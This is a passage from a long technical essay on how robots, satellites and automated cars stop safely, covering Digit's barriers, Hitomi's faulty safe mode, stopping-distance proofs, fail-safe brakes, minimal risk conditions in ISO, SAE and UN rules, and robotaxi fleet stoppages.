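This is a clear improvement, but the stop now depends on working motors, a correct reading of Digit's lean and software that can balance the robot. Digit also has to finish in a posture that holds without power, or it will fall a few seconds later. If the fault is in the balancing software, this kind of stop can't be relied on. Cutting the power would still stop the robot, but it would fall over where it stands.

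Agility says the controlled stop was not enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers when its movement or stability poses a risk. A fall inside the barriers may damage the robot and its load, but the robot does not hit anybody. Agility wants the fifth generation of Digit to work without barriers by keeping a safe distance from people, so the robot would depend on detecting people correctly.

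The field seems to be at an early stage. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility, told a trade-show audience that humanoids lacked even the basic "big red button" that stops a robot. According to the proposal for the new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and a third does not cover industrial sites.

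ISO is drafting a standard to close the gap. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Part 1*, lists it as a working draft in June 2025. The German standards body DIN records that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026. By June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, which still has to pass further rounds of comment and voting. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so even the finished standard will not cover how a humanoid in a home should stop.

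### The safe mode that broke a satellite

A satellite might seem better suited to doing nothing, since it has no ground to hit nearby and almost no friction. If it is not rotating, it goes on pointing the same way for some time, and if it is rotating slowly, it goes on rotating slowly. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory launched on 17 February 2016, nevertheless broke apart on 26 March, and the likely cause was its own safe mode. It had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

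The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss of the Hitomi satellite to a problem that began while it was standing still. Hitomi used gyroscopes to measure its rotation and a star tracker to correct their small, steady error. At about 03:22 Japanese time, it was due to finish turning towards a new target. The software then restarted the correction with settings that let the estimated error jump briefly. The star tracker probably dropped out before the estimate could settle, leaving it stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

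When the star tracker came back, its readings were correct but differed from the computed orientation by more than 1 degree. The software discarded them because its designers had set it to reject such readings as protection against occasional noise. The software used the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite one way by spinning up the other way, to cancel a rotation that did not exist. Hitomi began to rotate at about 22 degrees per hour, or once every 16 hours.

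Over the next hours its solar panels turned away from the Sun. Magnetic devices meant to reduce the wheels' stored momentum failed because they also depended on the computed orientation. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, close to their limit of 120. JAXA estimates that they passed the limit a few minutes later, and that the satellite then switched to a safe mode that steers with thrusters.

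This safe mode required a series of actions. Hitomi was to switch to its spare sensors, control computer and thrusters, and fire the thrusters to counter any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second. It was then to look for the Sun, turning about each of its three axes if necessary, point one side towards it and spin slowly until commands arrived from the ground. This final state was a good one, with steady power and a stable spin.

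To carry it out, the software needed a table of how long to fire each of four thrusters for a given turning force. The table had separate columns for positive and negative directions about each axis. Every entry should have been positive or zero, but six of Hitomi's were negative. In JAXA's simplified example, the software needs 100 units of turning force in the negative direction about one axis, so thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 seconds each. With the wrong signs, the calculation gave −100 seconds for thrusters 2 and 4, and 0 for thrusters 1 and 3.

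A fuel-saving step then subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them. The smallest was −100, so this added 100 seconds to each, leaving thrusters 2 and 4 at 0 seconds and thrusters 1 and 3, which push in the positive direction, at 100. Every command to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up, as with the pendulum controller when its sign was reversed.

JAXA inferred the firing, since nobody received data from the satellite during this phase, but simulations with the wrong table reproduced the acceleration. JAXA's structural analysis found that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second around the axis on which Hitomi was turning. The long bench carrying one of its instruments would break off at about 125 degrees per second, some 20,000 times the speed at which the satellite had been drifting. JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at about 10:37, roughly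 half an hour after the safe mode began.

The wrong table had been on board for four weeks. Operators had planned to extend the bench on 28 February, which would change the satellite's mass distribution, so a support company recalculated the thruster settings beforehand. One software tool produced the table with negative numbers, but a second required positive ones. The operator was doing this job for the first time, had no manual, and did not know that the numbers had to be converted. A colleague asked another operator to run the settings through a simulator but did not make clear that the check was necessary, and nobody verified the result. JAXA then approved the upload without noticing the error. Because the wheels normally turned the satellite, the error could stay hidden until the thrusters were needed.

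Hitomi also had a gentler safe mode that used the wheels. According to JAXA, an independent Sun sensor with a wide enough view could have triggered this mode once the satellite had turned more than 30 degrees from the Sun. That would have happened hours before the last contact, by which time the angle had reached about 123 degrees. The switch would have reset the wrong estimate, and the satellite would not have needed its thrusters. Hitomi had a Sun sensor, but the designers did not use it as a trigger because its view was too narrow and they feared that unnecessary safe modes would interrupt observations. They relied on ground staff to detect a stuck estimate, but the staff did not receive clear enough instructions for doing so.

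If its thrusters had not fired, Hitomi would probably have survived at least until its next scheduled contact at 16:40, but it would not have been in a safe state. Its panels were facing away from the Sun, its available power was low, and its wheels had almost no capacity left to control it. Switching off the wheels as well would have made matters worse, because wheels pass their momentum back to the satellite as they slow down. Hitomi needed a command to recover, and a simulator run in February could have shown that its thrusters would push the wrong way.

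## Braking to a halt: what a stopping distance assumes

A car's brakes cannot push the wrong way as Hitomi's thrusters did, because friction always opposes the motion, but they can still take too long to stop the car. On a fast road, braking takes several seconds and may cover more than 100 m. Whether the car stops in time depends on the car, the road and whatever is ahead.

### Friction and the length of a stop

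Let *v* be the car's speed and *τ* the delay between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes take hold. During the delay the car covers *v* × *τ*. After that, the tyres can push back against the road with a force of at most *μ* × *m* × *g*. Here *m* is the car's mass, *g* is 9.81 metres per second every second, and *μ* is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well these tyres grip this road. Dividing the force by the mass gives a deceleration of *μ* × *g*. A car that slows steadily at this rate takes *v*/(*μ* × *g*) seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2. The whole stop therefore takes

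*d* = *v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2 × *μ* × *g*)

A vehicle moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 15 m during a half-second delay before braking. Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7 for a good road, braking takes another 66 m, for a total of about 81 m. On a snowy road, with an assumed coefficient of 0.2, braking takes 229 m and the total is about 244 m.

Suppose the car's software assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 when the true value is 0.2, and a lorry is standing 100 m ahead. The model predicts that the car will stop with 19 m to spare. With the true value, the car reaches the lorry at about 24 m/s, having lost only 37% of its kinetic energy. Stopping removed wheel slip from the cleaning robot's equation, but the car still depends on friction to stop. If the model is wrong about friction, the stop fails along with everything else the car had planned.

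A car whose software has only stopped recognising road signs can still stop in 81 m on a good road. If the wheels have just slipped in a way the model ruled out, braking may still be the best option, but nobody can say where the car will stop.

The formula also assumes a level road. On a road that falls 1 m in every 10, gravity cancels about half of the braking force available on snow, so the 229 m stopping distance roughly doubles. The car's mass drops out of the formula only if the tyres limit the braking. If the brakes are the weaker part, a heavier load lengthens the stop, as it did for Zhong and colleagues' robot.

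### States from which no braking helps

When the car on the snowy road is 100 m from the lorry, braking can no longer prevent a crash. If steering can't either, the car is in what robotics researchers call an inevitable collision state. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023), which concerns robots moving among pedestrians, defines this as a state that, once entered, inevitably leads to a collision within a specific time. If there is room to steer around the lorry, the car can still avoid the crash, but not with a fallback that only brakes.

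Whether the car can brake in time depends on the road's actual friction, whatever value its software assumes. On snow, the car must start braking at least 244 m before the lorry to avoid hitting it. The software uses the wrong friction and calculates this distance as 81 m. For the 163 m in between, or more than five seconds of driving, the software still counts braking as a safe fallback, although the car can no longer stop in time.

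A controller therefore has to make sure in advance that it will be able to stop. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from city traffic. An automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, and a parked van hides two people waiting to cross. With a half-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs about 15 m to stop. If somebody steps out when the car is 10 m away, it can stop in time only if it has already slowed to about 20 mph, or to 12 mph on snow. The car has to slow down for people it can't see, so it needs to recognise that a van could be hiding someone.

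Bagschik and colleagues adopt a definition under which a car is in a safe state when it is driving within the limits of its functions, at a safe speed and with adequate distances. Their safety goal is for the car to approach the crossing at an "adequate" speed. They leave "adequate" vague on purpose, because the right speed depends on the weather, the view and other conditions that the car must assess as it drives.

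The decision to brake can also depend on a prediction. *SAFER* (2022), a collision-avoidance system for robots, predicts the robot's path over a set time and applies maximum braking if that path meets an obstacle. If a collision appears only in a longer prediction, a policy trained by reinforcement learning corrects the command instead. The set time has to be long enough for the robot to stop. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m in one second, but it needs 2.5 m to stop if it can slow down by only 0.8 m/s every second. With a one-second prediction, it would start its emergency stop half a metre too late.

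### What a proof of safe stopping assumes

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, work out exactly how much distance a wheeled robot has to keep. Their controller may always brake, and a robot that has stopped may always stay where it is. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to every obstacle is large enough. Four numbers describe the robot:

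- *v*, its current speed
- *b*, the braking it can count on
- *A*, its greatest acceleration
- *ε*, the longest time between two of its decisions

If the obstacles never move, the distance must be greater than

*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1) × (*A* × *ε*²/2 + *ε* × *v*)

The first part is the braking distance from the current speed. The rest covers the worst case before the next decision, in which the robot accelerates fully for *ε* seconds and travels *A* × *ε*²/2 + *ε* × *v* further. Braking from the higher speed then adds *A*/*b* times that distance.

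If obstacles can move at up to speed *V*, one of them may head straight for the robot until the robot has stopped. Stopping takes up to *ε* + (*v* + *A* × *ε*)/*b* seconds, so the robot needs an additional distance of *V* multiplied by that time. A robot that is travelling at 1 m/s, can accelerate or brake by 1 m/s every second, and decides every 0.05 seconds needs 0.60 m among stationary obstacles and 1.70 m among obstacles that can approach at 1 m/s. If a slippery floor halves the braking, the second distance rises to 3.30 m.

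Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover that handles both a controller's decisions and the continuous motion between them. The proof shows that a moving robot is always far enough from every obstacle to stop by braking immediately. This is trivially true at the start, when the robot is at rest, and no choice the controller is allowed to make can change it. Because *b*, *V* and the other quantities are symbols in the proof, the result holds for any values an engineer puts in.

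The guarantee for moving obstacles, called passive safety, is that the robot will already be standing still if a collision happens. This definition counts every stationary robot as safe, including one that has just stopped in front of a forklift. It therefore assumes one of the five premises behind a stop, that being at rest is safe in that place. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

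Their remedy is passive friendly safety, under which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop. If an obstacle reacts within *t*ₒ seconds and can brake by at least *b*ₒ, this adds

*V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + *t*ₒ × *V*

A forklift that travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a driver who reacts within one second needs 5.25 m of extra room. By the theorem, the forklift can then stop without hitting the robot, though its driver still has to brake. Leaving this room requires a larger model, because the robot's model must now include something about other people's brakes and reactions.

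Another theorem applies to robots that cannot see in every direction. Such a robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, because there may be an obstacle just beyond its edge. The theorem's guarantee does not cover obstacles that come from outside the robot's view, for example from behind.

These conditions can greatly reduce a robot's safe speed. For the same acceleration, braking and reaction time, Mitsch and colleagues calculate that a robot with 1.25 m of clearance in a corridor can safely drive at 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.77 m/s if obstacles can approach at 1 m/s. With 25 cm of clearance in a doorway, these speeds fall to 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. Another robot in their comparison, which decides every 0.1 seconds and allows for obstacles moving at 2 m/s, is not allowed to drive through the doorway.

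Because a real robot can depart from any model, Mitsch and colleagues add a monitor that compares each new set of measurements with what the model allows. If the two disagree, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. Like Zhong and colleagues' braking manoeuvre, stopping is reliable if the software has only picked a bad action, because the theorem covers the braking that replaces it. But if the monitor detects that the robot is slowing by less than *b*, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

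### Following another car

A car on a motorway would never have enough room if it allowed for every other vehicle driving straight at it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a less demanding set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They begin with a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it, and it could rule out such situations only by staying in the car park. The researchers therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

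For a car following another in a single lane, the safe distance answers one worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the car behind accelerates until its response time is over and only then starts to brake. Let *w* be the speed of the car in front and *B* the hardest braking that the car behind allows for. With the other letters as before, and *ε* now the response time, the distance is

*v* × *ε* + *A* × *ε*²/2 + (*v* + *A* × *ε*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

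or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to exactly the ground robot's distance for stationary obstacles. The last term subtracts the distance that the car in front will cover while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car behind has a response time of half a second, during which it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a gap of 52 m is enough. If the car behind treats the one in front as a stationary obstacle, it needs 108 m. If it allows for the other car turning round and driving towards it at 30 m/s, as passive safety would require, it needs 306 m. The smaller distances make ordinary traffic possible, but they require stronger assumptions about the driver in front.

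| What needs a limit | Passive safety | Passive friendly safety | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own braking | at least *b* | at least *b* | at least *b* |
| Own acceleration | at most *A* | at most *A* | at most *A* |
| Own reaction time | at most *ε* | at most *ε* | at most *ε* |
| Others' speed | at most *V* | at most *V* | measured, and never backwards |
| Others' braking | no assumption | at least *b*ₒ | at most *B* |
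| Others' reaction time | no assumption | at most *t*ₒ | no assumption |

The two limits on how hard others brake are a minimum and a maximum. A robot trying to avoid being hit must allow for others with weak brakes, while a car following another must allow for the car ahead having strong ones. An engineer who assumed average brakes would be too optimistic in both cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies and there may be an accident. In the example, if the car in front braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap would grow from 52 m to 63 m. The car behind can't know how good the other car's brakes are, and if it assumed a very high *B*, it would be back to treating every car as stationary, so they want regulators to set reasonable values. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a crash,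 but a regulation does not prevent the car in front from braking harder. The car in front could also run into a stationary lorry, which would stop it much faster than any brakes could.

They also suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow, so the car has to identify the surface it is driving on. Snow under both cars is less of a problem here than it was with the stationary lorry. If a friction coefficient of 0.2 limits the braking of both cars, a gap of 23 m is enough, because the car in front also takes longer to stop. If only the car behind is on snow, it needs a gap of 196 m.

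The mathematics behind these rules is sound. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as more about breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than about how to drive, so that following the rules guarantees collision avoidance as a theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, another theorem prover for systems of this kind. It then turns the verified model into a program and uses monitors to measure how well a driving simulation agrees with the model. Neither the proof nor the simulation can establish whether *b* and *B* are right for a particular road on a particular day.

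### When worst-case limits are enough

A defender of braking can point out that these theorems assume very little compared with a learned model of how pedestrians behave. Mitsch and colleagues do not predict any obstacle's path or goal. An obstacle may change direction any number of times, and the robot still stops before contact, provided that the obstacle's speed stays below *V* and the brakes deliver at least *b*.

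The car also doesn't need an exact value for friction. If its designers assume only that *μ* is at least 0.2, and it always keeps 244 m of clear road ahead at 30 m/s, it can stop on a dry, wet or snowy road without estimating friction. If friction unexpectedly fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the model the car uses for normal driving would be wrong, but the car could still stop within that distance. The weaker-assumptions reply therefore succeeds in this case.

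If the car can see only 81 m of clear road, the same assumption limits it to about 17 m/s (61 km/h), even on a dry summer day. Few passengers would accept that, so designers will want to use a better estimate when conditions are good. Mitsch and colleagues let *b* be either the minimum in the specification of the robot's brakes or the braking that is actually achievable on the current terrain. With the second choice the robot can drive faster, but its stop depends on an estimate of that braking and fails if the estimate is too high.

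Worst-case limits also have to cover errors in the robot's measurements. If its measured position may be wrong by up to 20 cm, it has to keep another 20 cm of distance. If its measured speed may be too low, it has to plan for the highest speed consistent with the measurement. If the limit on obstacle speed covers only 95% of obstacles, the guarantee is only probabilistic.

Even a limit that looked pessimistic can be false. On wet ice with a friction coefficient of, say, 0.1, the car needs 474 m to stop from 30 m/s, but it has only 244 m of clear road. A few worst-case limits can be enough for a reliable stop, but somebody has to choose them for the places where the machine will operate and keep it out of places where they don't hold.

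### A stop without electronics

Braking normally depends on sensors, computers and power as well as friction. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can brake without sensors, computers or power after a failure. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a prototype of the system's hydraulics into a Volkswagen Golf.

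The car stores hydraulic pressure. While its electronics work, they send a regular signal. When the signal stops, a valve opens and releases the pressure to the brakes through a second valve, whose setting determines how hard the car brakes. The mechanism also holds the steering wheel at its current angle with moderate force, so the car follows a predictable arc and a human driver can still intervene. After the signal stops, the car brakes "blindly", as Duerr and colleagues put it, without needing any electrical part to work.

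At the moment of the stop, the car predicts nothing. All the predicting has happened beforehand, because the electronics adjust the second valve every quarter of a second. Each time, the planning software works out what would happen if the car failed within the next quarter of a second, in five steps:

1. It predicts up to 10 seconds ahead and gives each point along the car's path, at each moment, a penalty for the risk of being there. The penalties cover other vehicles and places where the car should not stop, such as railway tracks.
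2. It considers different settings of the valve, from gentle braking of 1 m/s every second to hard braking of 9.
3. For each setting, it calculates the car's path on the assumption that the car drives on at its present speed until the failure and then slows at a constant rate.
4. It averages the penalties over all the moments at which the failure could happen, including those while the valve is still moving.
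5. It chooses the setting with the lowest average.

In one of Duerr and colleagues' examples, a car has another following close behind and a road crossing ahead. The best setting brakes the car gently enough that the one behind doesn't hit it, and hard enough that it stops before the crossing. Always braking as hard as possible would need less planning, but could cause a rear-end collision.

An exhaustive search over settings and failure times would take too long for a device that the car may never use. The main result is that the new method finds the same answer in about 11% of the time by calculating some of the sums in advance, on processors as modest as the one in a Raspberry Pi 3. Duerr and colleagues say that their tests, which used random patterns of risk and simulated traffic, covered only a limited set of scenarios. The tests are good evidence that the method is fast and finds the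 best setting for the risks it receives, but they can't show that the predicted risks are right.

The design protects well against a sudden loss of power or a computer crash, because the valve's setting is based on healthy sensors and is at most a quarter of a second old. It protects much less against an invalidated model. If the computer is working but uses the wrong friction value, it keeps sending its signal, so the hydraulic stop never starts. If the electronics then fail, the valve's setting is based on the same wrong value. If that setting is meant to slow the car by 5.5 m/s every second, the car should stop from 30 m/s in about 82 m, but on the snowy road the tyres can't deliver that deceleration, and it needs 229 m. The planner allows for some uncertainty about friction, but this helps only if the true value is within the range it allows for.

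Planning a quarter of a second at a time also has a drawback, which Duerr and colleagues acknowledge. As a car approaches a railway crossing, the planner chooses harder and harder braking so that the car would stop before the tracks. Once the car is no longer certain to stop in time, the planner switches to gentle braking so that the car would clear the crossing before it stops. If the electronics fail between these two stages, the car can come to rest on the tracks. Duerr and colleagues suggest that the planner should also take its later decisions into account, which would require it to predict further ahead.

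## Standing still on the road

Even when a car has braked in time, two of the five premises behind a stop may still be false: that the car is safe at rest in that place, and that it will stay safe until help arrives. Both depend on where the car is standing, how fast the surrounding traffic is moving and how long the car has to wait.

Suppose an automated car stops in a motorway lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. If it waits half an hour for a recovery truck, 600 drivers come up behind it, and each has to notice that it isn't moving and brake or change lanes. If one driver in 10,000 fails, the chance that somebody hits the car is about 6%. If the truck clears the car in three minutes, only 60 drivers reach it and the chance falls to 0.6%. If the car is on a wide shoulder, the same drivers only have to stay in their lane.

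The figure of one in 10,000 is only an example, and the calculation treats the drivers as independent. In real traffic, a queue may soon form behind the stopped car and shield it, which moves the danger to the back of the queue. The danger also depends heavily on speed, since a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s has 14 times the kinetic energy it has at 8 m/s, a common speed on city streets. A robotaxi stopped on a slow street is less likely to cause a deadly crash, but it can still block an ambulance.

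### A minimal risk can still be a high one

A minimal risk condition is the stopped condition that an automated car should reach when it cannot or should not complete a trip. The term comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, the system drives, but a person has to take over when asked. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, though it may be limited to certain roads or weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

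ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) adopts SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition of a safe state requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but this one does not. "Minimal" means only the lowest risk among the car's available options, all of which may be bad. A car that breaks down in the middle lane of a motorway can be in a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

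The ISO standard covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car into this condition. It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. Its first part sets detailed requirements and tests only for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which end in a traffic lane.

Whether a car stops in a straight line or within its lane can matter. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 108 km/h needs about 112 m to stop. If it travels straight while the road bends with a radius of 1 km, it ends up about 6 m to one side, which is more than the width of a lane. From 60 km/h, it needs only 35 m and ends up 60 cm to the side. An in-lane stop avoids this problem by steering, but the car has to detect where the lane is.

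According to ISO, the aim is to stop "in the safest achievable way", which isn't necessarily the fastest. The stopping manoeuvre can break traffic rules, for example by ending in a lane, if this keeps the risk down. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal driving by itself. If the driving system is too badly damaged to carry out any manoeuvre, a separate function stops the vehicle in its path, much as Duerr and colleagues' hydraulic brake would.

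The standard also defines "standstill management", the actions that keep the car in its minimal risk condition after it has stopped. It therefore treats standing still as something the car has to keep doing. The standard doesn't cover how the system detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

### What a car can reach and what it should reach

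Another weakness in the definition is that J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Taken literally, this means a system always reaches its minimal risk condition, because whatever it manages to do is the best it can do.

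Smith argues that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. A car that can only stop in its current lane would qualify as level 4, since stopping there is its minimal risk condition. But such a car has long been the standard example of level 3. If the driver doesn't take over, it stops, but it doesn't reliably reach the shoulder.

He therefore proposes two definitions. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. He applies them to three cases:

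- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help can be both the attainable and the expected condition.
- A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle. Stopping in the lane can again be both.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the attainable condition, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, because the road and the rest of the car would allow it.

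In the deer strike, the driving system has failed even if it then makes the best available choice. Smith does not want the damaged car to head blindly for the shoulder, and he does not think every such failure deserves blame, since safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail. But he points out that, unlike a human driver blinded in the same accident, a car can be built with spare sensors and a backup power supply. Under his proposal, a car without them must still meet the same standard.

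Smith acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, could belong to either, especially in a car designed from the start to drive itself.

His distinction is useful for deciding what to demand of a manufacturer, but not for judging whether the car is safe. The car with the broken driveshaft has met its expected condition, but it is still standing in a traffic lane and is as dangerous to a driver coming up behind as the car that hit a deer.

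### What the United Nations requires

Manufacturers in many countries have to meet international rules on how an automated car stops. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, while a driver stays ready to take over. The original rules took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty records list 57 parties.

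When such a system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds before beginning what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, such as a loss of power. During the manoeuvre it slows the car, normally by no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed, the car could travel 361 m during the 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking. The system may therefore have to drive competently for more than half a kilometre after detecting that it needs to hand over.

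The manoeuvre has to end in the place that reduces risk the most "under the given circumstances", which could be an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane, among others. The circumstances include failures of the system itself, so this requirement is closer to Smith's attainable condition than to his expected one.

But the regulation also sets a requirement that applies whatever has just broken. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it is designed to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. A system that can only stop the car in its own lane is therefore limited to 60 km/h at all times. This rule is sensible because it makes the manufacturer compensate for a poor fallback during normal operation, by accepting longer trips, instead of letting the weakness lead to a crash.

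Changing lanes requires far more knowledge than braking. The car has to sense what is ahead, beside and behind it, and it may not change lanes if a failure makes that unsafe. Even if it detects no vehicle approaching in the next lane, it has to assume that one is coming from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. In a traffic lane, the assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, capped at 160 km/h. On a hard shoulder, it is the lower of 80 km/h and the car's own speed plus 40 km/h.

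Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h and needs to move into a slower lane. It has to allow for a vehicle approaching from behind at 160 km/h. The regulation aims to keep that vehicle from having to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and to leave a gap at least as long as the distance the car travels in half a second. If the other driver starts to brake after 1.4 seconds, the car needs about 109 m of clear road behind it. Reaching a better stopping place therefore depends on working rear sensors and on other drivers staying within assumed limits.

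Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input. This is a reasonable rule for a car with somebody in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi may have nobody on board, or only passengers who can't drive it.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for vehicles that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the versions as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, says the United States, China and Canada backed the rules under one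 treaty, while more than half of the 62 parties to the other voted, all in favour. An official expected the rules to come into force in January 2027.

These rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because "minimal" suggests that no better stop was possible. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, for example in a traffic lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

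There is a good argument for this flexibility, since a rule that always required stopping on the shoulder would not suit a car with a broken driveshaft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests. A safety case is a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of stopping place, and regulators need to learn from experience whether the justification was right.

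The reporting rules may make that difficult. SAE commented on a draft in April 2026, two months before the rules were adopted. According to the summary of its comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to report certain failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not cases where the car reached it in an unsafe location. The draft also did not define an unsafe location. If the final text is the same on this point, a car that stops just past a blind bend could count as a success.

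### When a whole fleet stops at once

A stopped robotaxi needs help, for example from a remote worker who responds to its query or a crew that moves it. An operator can provide this help cheaply as long as its cars need it at different times.

Suppose a city has 100 robotaxis, and each needs a crew once every 50 hours of driving. If a crew takes 15 minutes to reach and clear a car, two crews can clear eight cars an hour. The fleet needs help only about twice an hour, so a car rarely waits long. But if all 100 cars stop at once, the same two crews need 12.5 hours to clear them, and the same kind of stop lasts more than six hours on average.

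Cars in a fleet share software, maps, communication networks and remote staff, so a fault in any of these can stop many cars at once. Spare sensors inside each car don't help if every car is waiting for a response from the same server.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle lane of a ring road. No injuries were reported, but a passenger who gets out there has to cross moving traffic, and a recovery crew has to work in it.

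The lack of injuries is weak evidence that such stops are safe. If each stop had a 3% chance of injuring somebody, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 100 independent stops injured nobody. The stops in Wuhan also weren't independent, since they happened in the same city on the same day. The result might have been different at another hour or in fog.

A fleet can also run short of remote help when most of its cars are working well. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but their requests for remote confirmation spiked. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute. The queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 600 after 15 minutes, so a car that joins it then waits 10 minutes. If the car is waiting at a junction, it delays everybody behind it.

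The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could deal with dark signals, but a high success rate can still come with serious disruption. If one crossing in 100 had meant a long wait, there would have been 70 long waits in one day. Asking for confirmation is a cautious choice for a single car, since an answer normally arrives quickly. In a blackout, every car has the same reason to ask, so they all wait longer.

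On 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge while stationary. An electric car that isn't moving still uses power for its computers, sensors and lights. If these draw 2 kW, a car with 10 kWh left can wait for five hours. After that, it can't drive away even if the original problem has gone, and a crew has to charge or tow it.

Stopped cars can also get in each other's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of publicly documented incidents, describes a 2023 case in which around 10 robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, a neighbourhood with narrow streets. They clustered in the traffic lanes, blocked access and could not move. In such a place, a recovery truck may have to remove the first car before it can reach the second.

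This problem is likely to become more important as fleets grow. The International Energy Agency, cited in The Korea Herald, counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and forecast between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035. An operator can employ more staff than it needs on an ordinary day, but employing enough to handle every car stopping at once would be expensive. It is better for the cars to stop in parking spaces than in traffic lanes, because a hundred of them could then wait six hours without endangering anybody.

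### Blocked ambulances and missing denominators

A stop can also do harm without a collision. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way there. Three people died in the shooting and 14 were hospitalised. Tandon and colleagues report that the car stayed in the way until first responders steered it aside. They don't show that the delay changed any victim's outcome, but a delay in such an emergency can clearly be fatal.

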